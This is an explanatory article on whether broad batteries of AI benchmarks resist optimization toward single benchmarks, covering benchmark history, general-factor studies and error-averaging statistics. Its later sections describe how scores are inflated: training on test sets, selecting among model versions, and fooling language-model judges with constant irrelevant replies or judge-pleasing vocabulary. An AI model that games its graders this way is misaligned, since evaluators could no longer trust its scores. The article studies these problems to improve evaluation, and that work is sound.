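# Broad evaluation batteries as a defense against optimization toward single benchmarks

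## The argument for judging models on many benchmarks

AI researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. The resulting rankings influence the direction of the field. In 1987, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the most advanced AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods on a US defense agency's speech-to-text benchmark, and the result contributed to years of scarce funding. In 2012, a neural network's victory on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, set off the deep learning boom.

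Because so much depends on benchmark scores, developers have reason to train and tune their models toward the benchmarks others use to judge them, and a score can then rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. One proposed defense is a broad evaluation battery, which judges each model on many different benchmarks. Proponents hope that the only practical way for a model to do well on all of them is to become more capable in general.

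Suppose a developer's model scores 60 out of 100 on a well-known coding benchmark made up of short, self-contained puzzles. The developer trains the next version on thousands of similar puzzles, and it scores 75. Customers, who mostly want help with large existing programs, notice no difference. Practitioners call this "benchmaxxing". The conference organizer AI Engineer (2026), summarizing a talk by Nick Heiner, describes it as training toward benchmark success in ways that diverge from what users care about. People tend to make the accusation after a release, once they have tried the model and found it less capable than its benchmark scores suggested.

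If customers instead judge models by their average score on nine benchmarks, covering coding, law, translation, long documents and so on, the 15-point gain on coding puzzles raises that average by 15/9, or about 1.7 points. Raising the average by 15 points in the same way would take eight more campaigns, each with its own data to collect, and the coding puzzles would be of little use in any of them. The argument is that, with enough benchmarks, building a better model becomes easier than targeting each benchmark separately.

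A *battery* is a collection of benchmarks whose results an evaluator reports together, and each benchmark in it is a *component*. The *aggregate score* is the single number or rank that the evaluator computes from all the components. *Targeting* means choosing training data, tuning or model versions to raise the score on a known benchmark. Targeting is not necessarily dishonest, because a laboratory that tracks a coding benchmark while trying to make its model write better code is also targeting that benchmark.

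### How batteries grew

Language systems of the 2010s mostly handled one task each. To encourage models that share general linguistic knowledge across tasks, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built *GLUE* (General Language Understanding Evaluation) from nine English sentence-understanding tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a movie review or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Its leaderboard ranked systems by the plain average of their task scores.

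By July 2019 the best GLUE score was 88.4, above an estimate of 87.1 for human non-experts. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, which combined the two hardest GLUE tasks with six chosen from about 30 proposals. They wanted a "simple, hard-to-game measure of progress" toward general-purpose language understanding, so SuperGLUE was an early battery explicitly meant, in part, to resist gaming. They said they had no fair criterion for weighting the tasks, so they weighted them equally.

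Models reached roughly human level on SuperGLUE within about another year. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a much broader test, now known as MMLU, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. It was designed to measure the knowledge that models pick up from large bodies of text and to find their blind spots. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, averaged 43.9 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and its scores ranged from 69 percent on US foreign policy to 26 percent on college chemistry. MMLU can be considered a battery or a single benchmark depending on who is reporting, since its designers reported 57 subjects while later batteries have used the whole test as one component.

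BIG-bench, introduced in 2022, was even larger. According to *Beyond the Imitation Game*, the paper that introduced it, 450 authors at 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks on subjects as varied as childhood development, physics and social bias. Its stated purpose was to understand what language models could and could not do, both then and in the near future.

Later that year, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), addressed a different problem. Developers had been choosing which benchmarks to report, so some prominent models had no test in common. On average, a model had results on only 17.9 percent of what became HELM's core tests. HELM ran 30 models on 42 "scenarios", its word for a task in a particular domain and language, and raised that coverage to 96 percent. It also fixed the form of the prompts, which matters because a change of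 prompt could move the same model's score on the same scenario from 30 to 80 percent. For its 16 core scenarios, HELM measured accuracy and six other qualities, including fairness, robustness and efficiency. Liang and colleagues also called for "recognition of incompleteness", meaning that evaluators should list what their tests leave out, since nobody can test everything.

The batteries that get much of the attention in late 2026 are composite indices, which take existing benchmarks and boil them down to one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, comes from the research group Epoch AI. It had nearly 40 components at launch and 41 in June 2026. Its purpose is to place models on a single "general capability" scale, so that one can compare models released years apart even though each separate benchmark becomes too easy in the meantime. Not every model has taken every test, so a plain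 average would not work. Epoch AI borrows a method from educational testing, where students often sit different exams. It assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope, meaning how sharply the expected score climbs as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI estimates all of these quantities together from the table of known scores, and it includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent. The resulting C is the model's ECI. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

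The evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes the other prominent index, the Intelligence Index, and released its fifth version in October. The company describes it as a composite measure of capabilities "across tasks reflecting real-world usage today". The index is a weighted average of nine components in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each component counting for 5 to 15 percent. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points, but six different models each led at least one of the nine components.

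GLUE also had nine components, but the tasks in newer batteries are larger. A GLUE item was a sentence or a pair of sentences, whereas the knowledge-work component AA-Briefcase, as Artificial Analysis describes it, consists of 91 tasks drawn from simulated business projects that run for several weeks and come with thousands of files. More of the test material is now private as well. Tests with hidden questions or answers make up 60 percent of the index, and Artificial Analysis said it gave such tests more weight in an interim version in September 2026 to prevent gaming.

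### Three forms of targeting

Secrecy works better against some forms of targeting than others. The crudest form is training a model on the test questions. This can happen by accident, since developers train their models on text from the internet and some benchmark questions, such as those in MMLU, were collected by students from free online sources. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that they had a limited understanding of how much such contamination affected the models in HELM. Contamination can also be deliberate. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers trained "cheating" models on the test sets of all ten components of HELM-lite, a smaller relative of HELM. A private test set is the obvious countermeasure, and GLUE already kept the answers to four of its test sets private.

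Training on the test task means training on material that resembles a benchmark's tasks but doesn't contain its test questions. The developer with the coding puzzles did this. Hiding the test questions would not have prevented it, because anyone who knows what kind of question to expect can write similar ones. Entrants to GLUE were supposed to train this way, using the training set that came with each component. These sets ranged from 634 to 393,000 examples.

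GLUE's WNLI task shows how hard the resulting gains are to interpret. It tests whether a model can identify what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. For a long time, many entrants scored no better than if they had given the most common answer every time. Then in 2019, according to the SuperGLUE paper, several groups used a rule of thumb to generate extra training examples, and accuracy rose to 90.4 percent. Nobody could tell from the score alone whether the models had learned to work out what pronouns refer to or only to handle this style of sentence. A rise in one benchmark's score that does not carry over to other tests of the same ability is a *benchmark-specific gain*, and identifying one requires a second test.

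Choosing among model versions by score can also inflate a benchmark result, even if the model has seen nothing like the test. A developer trains many versions with different data, settings or random starting points, runs each on the benchmark and releases the highest-scoring one. Part of its lead will be luck. If twenty versions are equally good and their scores scatter around the same true value with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will on average be about 3.7 points above that value. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside 1,540 MMLU questions for choosing settings, so that developers could save the 14,079 test questions for the end. But the test questions are public too, so developers can still use them to choose among versions. A private test helps only if developers cannot submit version after version and see the scores.

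Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI research, argues that "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard," where hill-climbing means raising a score step by step. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) acknowledges that raising scores is expensive, but says developers have a much clearer playbook for it than for creating meaningful benchmarks. The case for breadth is that a large enough battery makes targeting the benchmarks more expensive than improving the model generally.

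### The four premises

Spelled out, the case rests on four premises.

1. The aggregate score of diverse benchmarks measures general capability.
2. A benchmark-specific gain moves the aggregate score little, and such gains do not add up across components.
3. With enough components, improving general capability is the cheapest way to a high aggregate score.
4. Whatever raises every listed component also raises performance on unlisted tasks.

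If all four hold, a developer who cares only about the aggregate score will still build a more capable model, and customers who rely on that score alone will not be badly misled.

In premise 1, general capability means competence across all the tasks that matter, including those that no benchmark covers. The composite indices' developers come close to asserting this premise. Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test, designed to capture a broad underlying capability, useful across many tasks, rather than specific skills. Artificial Analysis calls its index a "helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence".

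Premise 2 makes two claims. The first is that each benchmark contributes only a ninth of a nine-benchmark average, which is true by arithmetic. The second is that a developer can't overcome this by optimizing for each benchmark separately, which doesn't follow from the arithmetic. If a developer makes nine separate 15-point gains, each confined to one benchmark, the average rises by 15 points, just as it would if the battery were a single benchmark. The premise therefore needs some further reason why the gains wouldn't accumulate. Perhaps training for one benchmark lowers scores on another, or perhaps no developer has the resources to train for all nine.

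The second of those reasons leads to premise 3, that general improvement is easier than targeting every component of a battery. Versions of this idea are as old as the batteries. GLUE's rules allowed an entrant to train a separate model for each of the nine tasks, but Wang and colleagues included several tasks with so little training data that an entrant would need knowledge from the other tasks to do well on them. They expected this to make the one-model-per-task approach "uncompetitive" in the end. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a model would have to be "well-rounded" to succeed on their 57 subjects. A comment under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index's launch post, says that raising a model's ECI takes progress on multiple benchmarks that other models find difficult.

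Premise 4 extends the conclusion to skills the battery doesn't test. Without it, good scores on fifty benchmarks would be evidence of only those fifty skills. SuperGLUE's designers expected that significant progress on their eight tasks would require substantive innovations in core areas of machine learning, such as learning from few examples and transferring knowledge between tasks, and such advances ought to be useful elsewhere. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of benchmarks that claim generality, finds the same idea in how GLUE and SuperGLUE were presented, with success on the chosen tasks meant to show at least some progress toward language understanding as a whole.

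Premise 1 can be true even if premise 4 is false. Premise 1 concerns measurement and can be checked against existing models, whereas premise 4 concerns what happens when developers try to raise the score. An aggregate might rank today's models correctly and then stop doing so once developers begin to train toward it.

### The hope that distortions cancel

One reason to believe premises 1 and 2 is that each benchmark may be distorted in its own way, so that the errors cancel out across enough of them. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, examines the scales on which people plot progress. Most benchmarks are mixed collections of tasks, and the designer's choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. If a model suddenly solves 60 more problems on FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, it may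 have become much better at mathematics, or it may have acquired one missing skill that 60 similar problems all required. Lizka writes that one might hope such distortions "will mostly cancel out" in a "truly enormous set of tasks", but doubts that they would.

In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka is "pretty unsure" but skeptical overall about combining many benchmarks, and disclaims any real background in benchmarking or statistics. The first reservation is that the benchmarks' distortions may have common causes. For instance, when existing benchmarks cannot separate two similar models, people have a reason to build new ones that can, so a collection of everything would contain too many tasks at that level of difficulty. Most benchmarks are also not independent of one another, and Lizka suggests that 20 showing the same trend might amount to something like 3 data points. The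 other reservation is that a bigger mixture has a less clear scale, which makes it harder to keep track of what one was trying to measure and more tempting to settle for a vague notion of capability.

The distortions Lizka has in mind are mostly accidents of task selection. Extending the hope to targeting requires assuming that developers' gains from it are scattered across benchmarks as accidental errors might be. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards to reduce the effect of cherry-picked scores in developers' reports. But it concedes that developers can optimize for certain benchmarks, which makes its index, the ECI, overestimate some models. It also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the real gap between open and proprietary models is wider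 than the index shows.

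## Whether an aggregate score measures general capability

Premise 1 is that an aggregate score across diverse benchmarks measures general capability. Researchers disagree about what general capability is, and whether the premise is true can depend on the definition.

### Three definitions

The simplest definition of general capability is a model's expected performance over a range of tasks, weighted by how much each task matters. If the model's performance on task i is pᵢ and the task's weight is wᵢ, this is the sum of wᵢ × pᵢ over all the tasks. A battery's average estimates that sum from a small and not very random sample of tasks. The difficulty is choosing the weights, since a law firm and a software company would choose different ones.

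Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took this definition to its limit in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most. Nobody has to choose weights task by task, but nobody can calculate the result either, because no procedure computes K in general. It is also hard to see why a customer's tasks should matter in proportion to their simplicity.

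Psychology offers a second definition of general capability. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single variable, which he called g or general intelligence, accounts for this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treats AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. General capability is the *general factor*, the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models across many benchmarks. Each benchmark's weight in the factor is calculated from the data and is larger if its scores rise and fall with scores on the others. The factor therefore depends on which models and benchmarks are included.

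François Chollet rejected both approaches in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new tasks, given what a system already knew and how much experience it had. As Krakauer summarizes the argument, benchmarks measure skill, and a developer with enough training data can make a system skilled without any general reasoning ability.

Suppose model A scores 70 on coding, 70 on mathematics and 40 on translation, while model B scores 60, 60 and 90. With equal weights, B has the higher average, 70 to 60. But suppose that among existing models, coding and mathematics scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and only 0.1 with translation scores, and that all three have the same spread. A general factor calculated from those correlations weights the tests at about 0.70, 0.70 and 0.17, which gives A the higher weighted total, 105 to 99. Suppose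 both models then learn a newly invented card game. B plays well after 20 practice games and A needs 500, perhaps because A's developer raised its coding and mathematics scores by training it on huge numbers of practice problems. B is the more capable model by Chollet's definition, but the three test scores could not have shown this.

Premise 1 depends on the first definition, because customers care about how well a model does their tasks. The general factor matters mostly as evidence of how much the choice of weights affects the ranking. If one dimension accounted for nearly all the differences between models, almost any sensible weighting would put the models in the same order.

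### How researchers look for a general factor

The usual method is *principal component analysis*. It starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers rescale each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominates because of its units. With three benchmarks, each model is a point in three-dimensional space and the table is a cloud of points. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is a weighted sum of its scores. Each later component is the longest direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are as many components as benchmarks.

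A component's eigenvalue is the variance of the models' positions along it. Since each column contributes a variance of 1, the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks. In the example with coding, mathematics and translation, the first eigenvalue is 1.82, so the first component accounts for 1.82/3, or 61 percent, of the variance. It would account for 100 percent if all three scores were perfectly correlated, and about a third if they were uncorrelated.

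Even a cloud of random points is longest in some direction. *Parallel analysis* accounts for this by running the same calculation on many tables of random numbers with the same shape as the real one. A real component passes only if its eigenvalue exceeds a set share, typically 95 percent, of the corresponding random ones.

A related method, factor analysis, first separates the variance that benchmarks have in common from the variance specific to each. A percentage of this common variance is not comparable with a percentage of the total variance.

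### What the studies found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed data from HELM and concluded that capabilities did not reduce to a single factor. It found three, which it interpreted as comprehension, language modeling and reasoning, though its statistical model fit the small sample poorly. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modeling, so improving one ability might weaken another.

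Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used about twenty times as many models and found one strong general factor. Pairs of their tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, also found a dominant first component, which amounted to a weighted average of all their benchmarks.

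In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham analyzed the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component again gave every benchmark a positive weight. Models scored high on the second, which was borderline significant in a parallel analysis, if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

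Three studies from 2026 found more dominant factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu) both used scores from Artificial Analysis. *AGC-Bench* found a similar pattern within creativity tests alone.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% for the largest factor, 82% for all three |
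| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those from 2023 or later, out of 39 | about 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creativity domains | 81.5% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |

The shares depend heavily on which tests are included. Nine of the twelve tests that Ilić and Gignac used consisted of MMLU questions, and they acknowledge that this similarity may have inflated their factor. Epoch AI used a more varied collection, including games, video and computer use, which may be why its share was the lowest for any single dominant component. Haznitrama and colleagues built three tests from instruments that psychologists use on people. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. But one of the tests,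 the visual pattern puzzles called Raven's matrices, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from ten models at most, but it illustrates how a battery could have a strong general factor and still miss an ability.

Krakauer argues that the general factor is already weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent among four released from September 2024 onward, after developers began to build models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer concedes that four models are far too few to establish a trend. Zhu's figure of 79.4 percent, based on data from July 2026, suggests that the factor has survived so far.

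### When two tests of the same battery disagree

Zhu asked whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and multi-step tasks, measure anything that a single general score doesn't. The Artificial Analysis leaderboard had 421 usable model configurations, counting one model at two reasoning settings as two. Of these, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks, four of which were economic.

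The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own in the structural test. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the random-data threshold of 1.79, but the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. The battery therefore had one dimension under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

The predictive test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Their simple average accounted for 77 percent of the variance in the hidden scores. Three separate factors accounted for 81 percent, a small but statistically clear improvement. The factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better, so the average was missing predictive information across the whole battery. The factors' advantage held for linear prediction methods, which worked best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees.

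The two tests disagree because a second dimension must be large to stand out from random data when there are only 96 rows, but even a small one can measurably improve predictions. Finding one factor with parallel analysis therefore does not mean that one number contains all the useful information. The predictive test is also limited, because three economic benchmarks were always available to help predict the fourth. Zhu did not try hiding all four at once, which would have been a harder test of whether they add anything new.

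### What the one-number assumption gives up

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a single dimension from the start. The formula from the previous section has the compact form

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and C, D and α stand for capability, difficulty and slope. With a slope of 1, a model one unit more capable than the benchmark is difficult should score 73 percent, and a model one unit less capable should score 27 percent.

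Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. They chose the values of C, D and α that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, so they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

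Since σ always rises, the formula implies that a model with a higher C should score higher on every benchmark. Real models often break this rule. For example, six models each led at least one component of the latest Intelligence Index. The fitting procedure can only treat such reversals as errors. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A customer who used C alone to choose a model for images could choose the wrong one.

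They say that a single number cannot fully describe a model but defend it as a useful simplification, and the evidence for this is fairly good. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variance. C also predicted a model's "time horizon", which measures how long a person would take to do the tasks the model can complete. Among models left out of the fit, C accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of that measure, compared with a median of 62 percent for individual benchmarks.

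The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues think theirs lean toward mathematics and reasoning, and they point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. A later section covers Epoch AI's own test of how much gaming affects the index.

Averages have a simpler problem, which is that they hide unevenness. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, proposed a measure called *harmony*, which describes how evenly a model performs across the subdomains of a benchmark. For each subdomain they calculate how close its accuracy is to the model's overall accuracy μ:

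closeness = exp(−((accuracy − μ)/b)²),

where b controls how quickly closeness falls with distance. They multiply this by the subdomain's share of the questions and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Harmony is the entropy of those numbers, −Σ p log p, divided by log k, where k is the number of subdomains. It runs from 0 to 1.

On a benchmark with four equally large subdomains, a model that scores 55 percent on each has a harmony of 1. A model that scores 70 percent on three and 10 percent on the fourth has the same average but, with the paper's rule for setting b, a harmony of 0.79. However, harmony can miss uneven performance. Uzunoğlu and colleagues illustrate a misleading average with a model that scores 90 percent in microbiology and 50 percent in plant biology. If those were the only two subdomains and had the same number of questions, both scores would be 20 points from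 the mean and harmony would be 1.

A study of 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks found that larger models did not always perform more evenly across a benchmark's subdomains. Harmony, the study's measure of this evenness, fell with size in the Qwen and Llama families and rose in Gemma and OLMo. During the training of two OLMo 2 models, harmony dipped and then rose steadily while average accuracy barely changed, so the average did not reflect most of the change in breadth. The study calculated harmony within single benchmarks, but evaluators could apply the idea to a battery by treating each component benchmark as a subdomain. That would reveal one or two inflated scores, but not equal inflation of all of them.

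### Why scores rise together

A strong general factor supports premise 1 only if it reflects something that carries over to other tasks. Krakauer distinguishes *psychometric g*, the first component, which describes correlations between test scores, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that causes those correlations. Some psychologists accept psychometric g but deny psychological g, arguing for instance that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities.

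Epoch AI describes the same two possibilities for AI as a "deep" world and a "contingent" world. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, there are many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

A general factor can also appear when skills are unrelated, because richer developers can spend more on all of them. Suppose three developers have budgets of $10 million, $20 million and $30 million, and each divides its money evenly among ten such skills, with one benchmark per skill. If scores rise in proportion to spending, the richest developer will come first on every benchmark and the poorest will come last. The first principal component will then account for all of the variance in scores, even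 though no skill helps with any other.

Burnham regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models at the time were not also exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they cannot have been trained for, to see whether the results follow the general factor. One obstacle is that outsiders do not know what a model was trained on, so they cannot tell what would be unusual for it.

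Another explanation is scale. Larger models trained with more computing power do better on most tests, so scores from a mix of large and small models will show a general factor even without another cause. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for size. According to Zhu, when Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

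Developers mostly don't publish the sizes of leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The first factor's share of the common variance dropped from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, although the uncertainty range included no drop. Krakauer made a similar adjustment with 19 models and five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Scale and time seem to account for some of the general factor but not most of it. Even the part explained by scale may reflect a real common ability, since developers may produce that ability by making models larger.

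Kearns frames the problem as one of *construct validity*, or whether a test measures what it claims to measure. Two tests of mathematical skill should agree with each other (convergent validity), and should agree more than either does with a geography quiz (discriminant validity). If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, the scores are evidence of what Kearns calls "benchmark performance", but not of a separate mathematical ability. A very strong general factor is therefore an awkward result for the designers of a diverse battery. It supports using a single number, but it also suggests that many of the components measure the same thing, without showing what that thing is.

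Even if a factor reflects something real and common, that something might be achievement rather than intelligence. In psychology, the distinction is roughly between doing well on an exam at the end of a course and solving a problem unlike any the student has seen. *Defining Intelligence* argues that current methods of training and testing AI can be expected to produce achievement or expertise. Ilić and Gignac leave the question open and give their factor the neutral name "artificial general ability", though Krakauer reads their results as favoring achievement. The correlations alone cannot distinguish the two, because a student who has studied hard for every exam and a student who learns quickly can get the same grades. For premise 1, the difference matters only on tasks that models have not prepared for, but the report card is supposed to predict performance on those tasks too.

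### Correlations under targeting

Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is g + s, where g is an ability common to all the benchmarks and s is specific to that benchmark. Among existing models, let g have a standard deviation of 10 points and each s a standard deviation of 5. Scores on any two benchmarks then have a correlation of 0.8, close to the average of 0.79 that Zhu found. A model that scores 15 points above average on one benchmark typically has a g 12 points above average, so the benchmark looks like a good guide to general ability.

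Suppose a developer trains on material that resembles the benchmark and raises s, the benchmark-specific part of the score, by 15 points. Anyone who relies on the old correlation will infer that the model's general ability rose by 12 points, when it didn't rise at all. The correlation was high because s varied little among earlier models. That small variation reflects what developers had done until then, and doesn't show how far one of them could raise s by trying.

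Human intelligence testing is a poor guide to whether a model's aggregate score measures general capability. Krakauer notes that laboratories optimize against known benchmarks, which creates a feedback loop that ordinary intelligence testing lacks. Kearns adds that the models available for study are not a representative sample of any stable population, partly because companies may release only those that did well in their own tests.

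The general factor remained strong in these studies even though developers were already targeting popular benchmarks when they built the models. Targeting may have had little effect so far compared with general improvement. But the same correlations could also appear if every serious developer had targeted the same benchmarks about equally hard. In that case, the rankings depend on equal preparation, which a later section examines, and could change as soon as one developer prepares more than the rest.

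## How breadth dilutes gains on single benchmarks

Premise 2 is that a gain specific to one benchmark changes the aggregate score little and that such gains do not add up across components. In a battery of 20 components, a 20-point gain on one component raises the mean by 1 point, but the same gain on every component raises it by 20. Breadth therefore protects the mean only from gains limited to a few components.

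Scores can rise across a battery because a developer targets each benchmark in turn, or because the benchmarks share a flaw that lets one change raise many scores without making the model more capable. The damage from a shared flaw depends on how strongly it correlates the benchmarks' errors.

### Errors that averaging removes

As in the previous section, let a model's score on benchmark i be g + sᵢ, where g is general capability and sᵢ is everything specific to the benchmark, including luck and an answer format that happens to suit the model. The score, g and sᵢ are all differences from the average model. Let each sᵢ have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, and let g be independent of them all.

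The mean of m components equals g plus the mean of the s terms, so the error in the aggregate score is (s₁ + … + sₘ)/m. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², and taking the mean divides the total by m²:

error variance = [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²]/m² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m.

Adding components shrinks only the last term. The other term, ρσ², comes from error shared by all the benchmarks, so averaging doesn't reduce it. With σ² = 1 and 20 components, the error variance is 0.05 if the specific parts are uncorrelated. If their correlation is 0.3, the variance is 0.335, and adding more components can't bring it below 0.3.

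*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves the same formula for panels of automated judges and restates it as an effective number of independent judges, m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). By that measure, 20 benchmarks with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 3 independent ones. This happens to match Lizka's guess for 20 benchmarks that show the same trend.

### How much of a selected lead is real

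When a developer releases the highest-scoring of many versions of a model, only part of that version's lead over the average is real. If general capability also has variance 1 and everything follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the expected real share is

1/(1 + error variance).

| Components | Error variance at ρ = 0 | Real share | Error variance at ρ = 0.3 | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
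| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 83% | 0.44 | 69% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.335 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.307 | 77% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few components. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 1 component to 5 raises the real share by 19 percentage points, while going from 20 to 100 raises it by less than 2.

A broad battery also helps the developer choose a better version, even when its components share a good deal of error. When the developer picks from 20 versions using one benchmark, the winner scores 2.6 points above the average version, and 1.3 of those points are real. With 20 components whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, the lead shrinks to 2.2 points, but 1.6 of them are real.

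A developer can regain some of the error by trying more candidates. Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overstatement of the selected candidate is at most √(2v ln K), where v is the error variance of the mean and K is the number of candidates. Going from 20 candidates to 400 doubles ln K, which raises this limit by 41 percent. The result requires extreme errors to be rare. If the developer uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, the errors must meet the same requirement after each round, and they would not if the developer were exploiting a flaw.

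Selection of this kind has happened on Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the boost from such testing at only about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it disappears as new votes come in. New votes remove the effect of luck, but not a stable advantage specific to the benchmark, such as a writing style that the site's voters like more than other users do.

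### Where shared errors come from

Answer format is one source of shared error. Multiple-choice benchmarks on law, chemistry and history cover different subjects, but a model can improve on all of them by getting better at spotting the right option. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recounts the old criticism that such questions mainly test whether someone can rank or check given answers rather than produce one. Models even beat chance when they see the options without the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the soda because it is the only drink, or infer that the question is probably about recycling.

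Many benchmarks with open-ended answers also use a language model as the grader, so a trick that fools one judge may raise several components. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a "model" giving the same irrelevant response to every prompt achieved top-ranked scores on three such benchmarks. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a subtler case involving a system that identified defects and explained its reasoning. After a prompt change made the system adopt vocabulary that the judge scored highly, the pass rate for its explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but its precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

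Using a different judge for each component would help less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94 percent.

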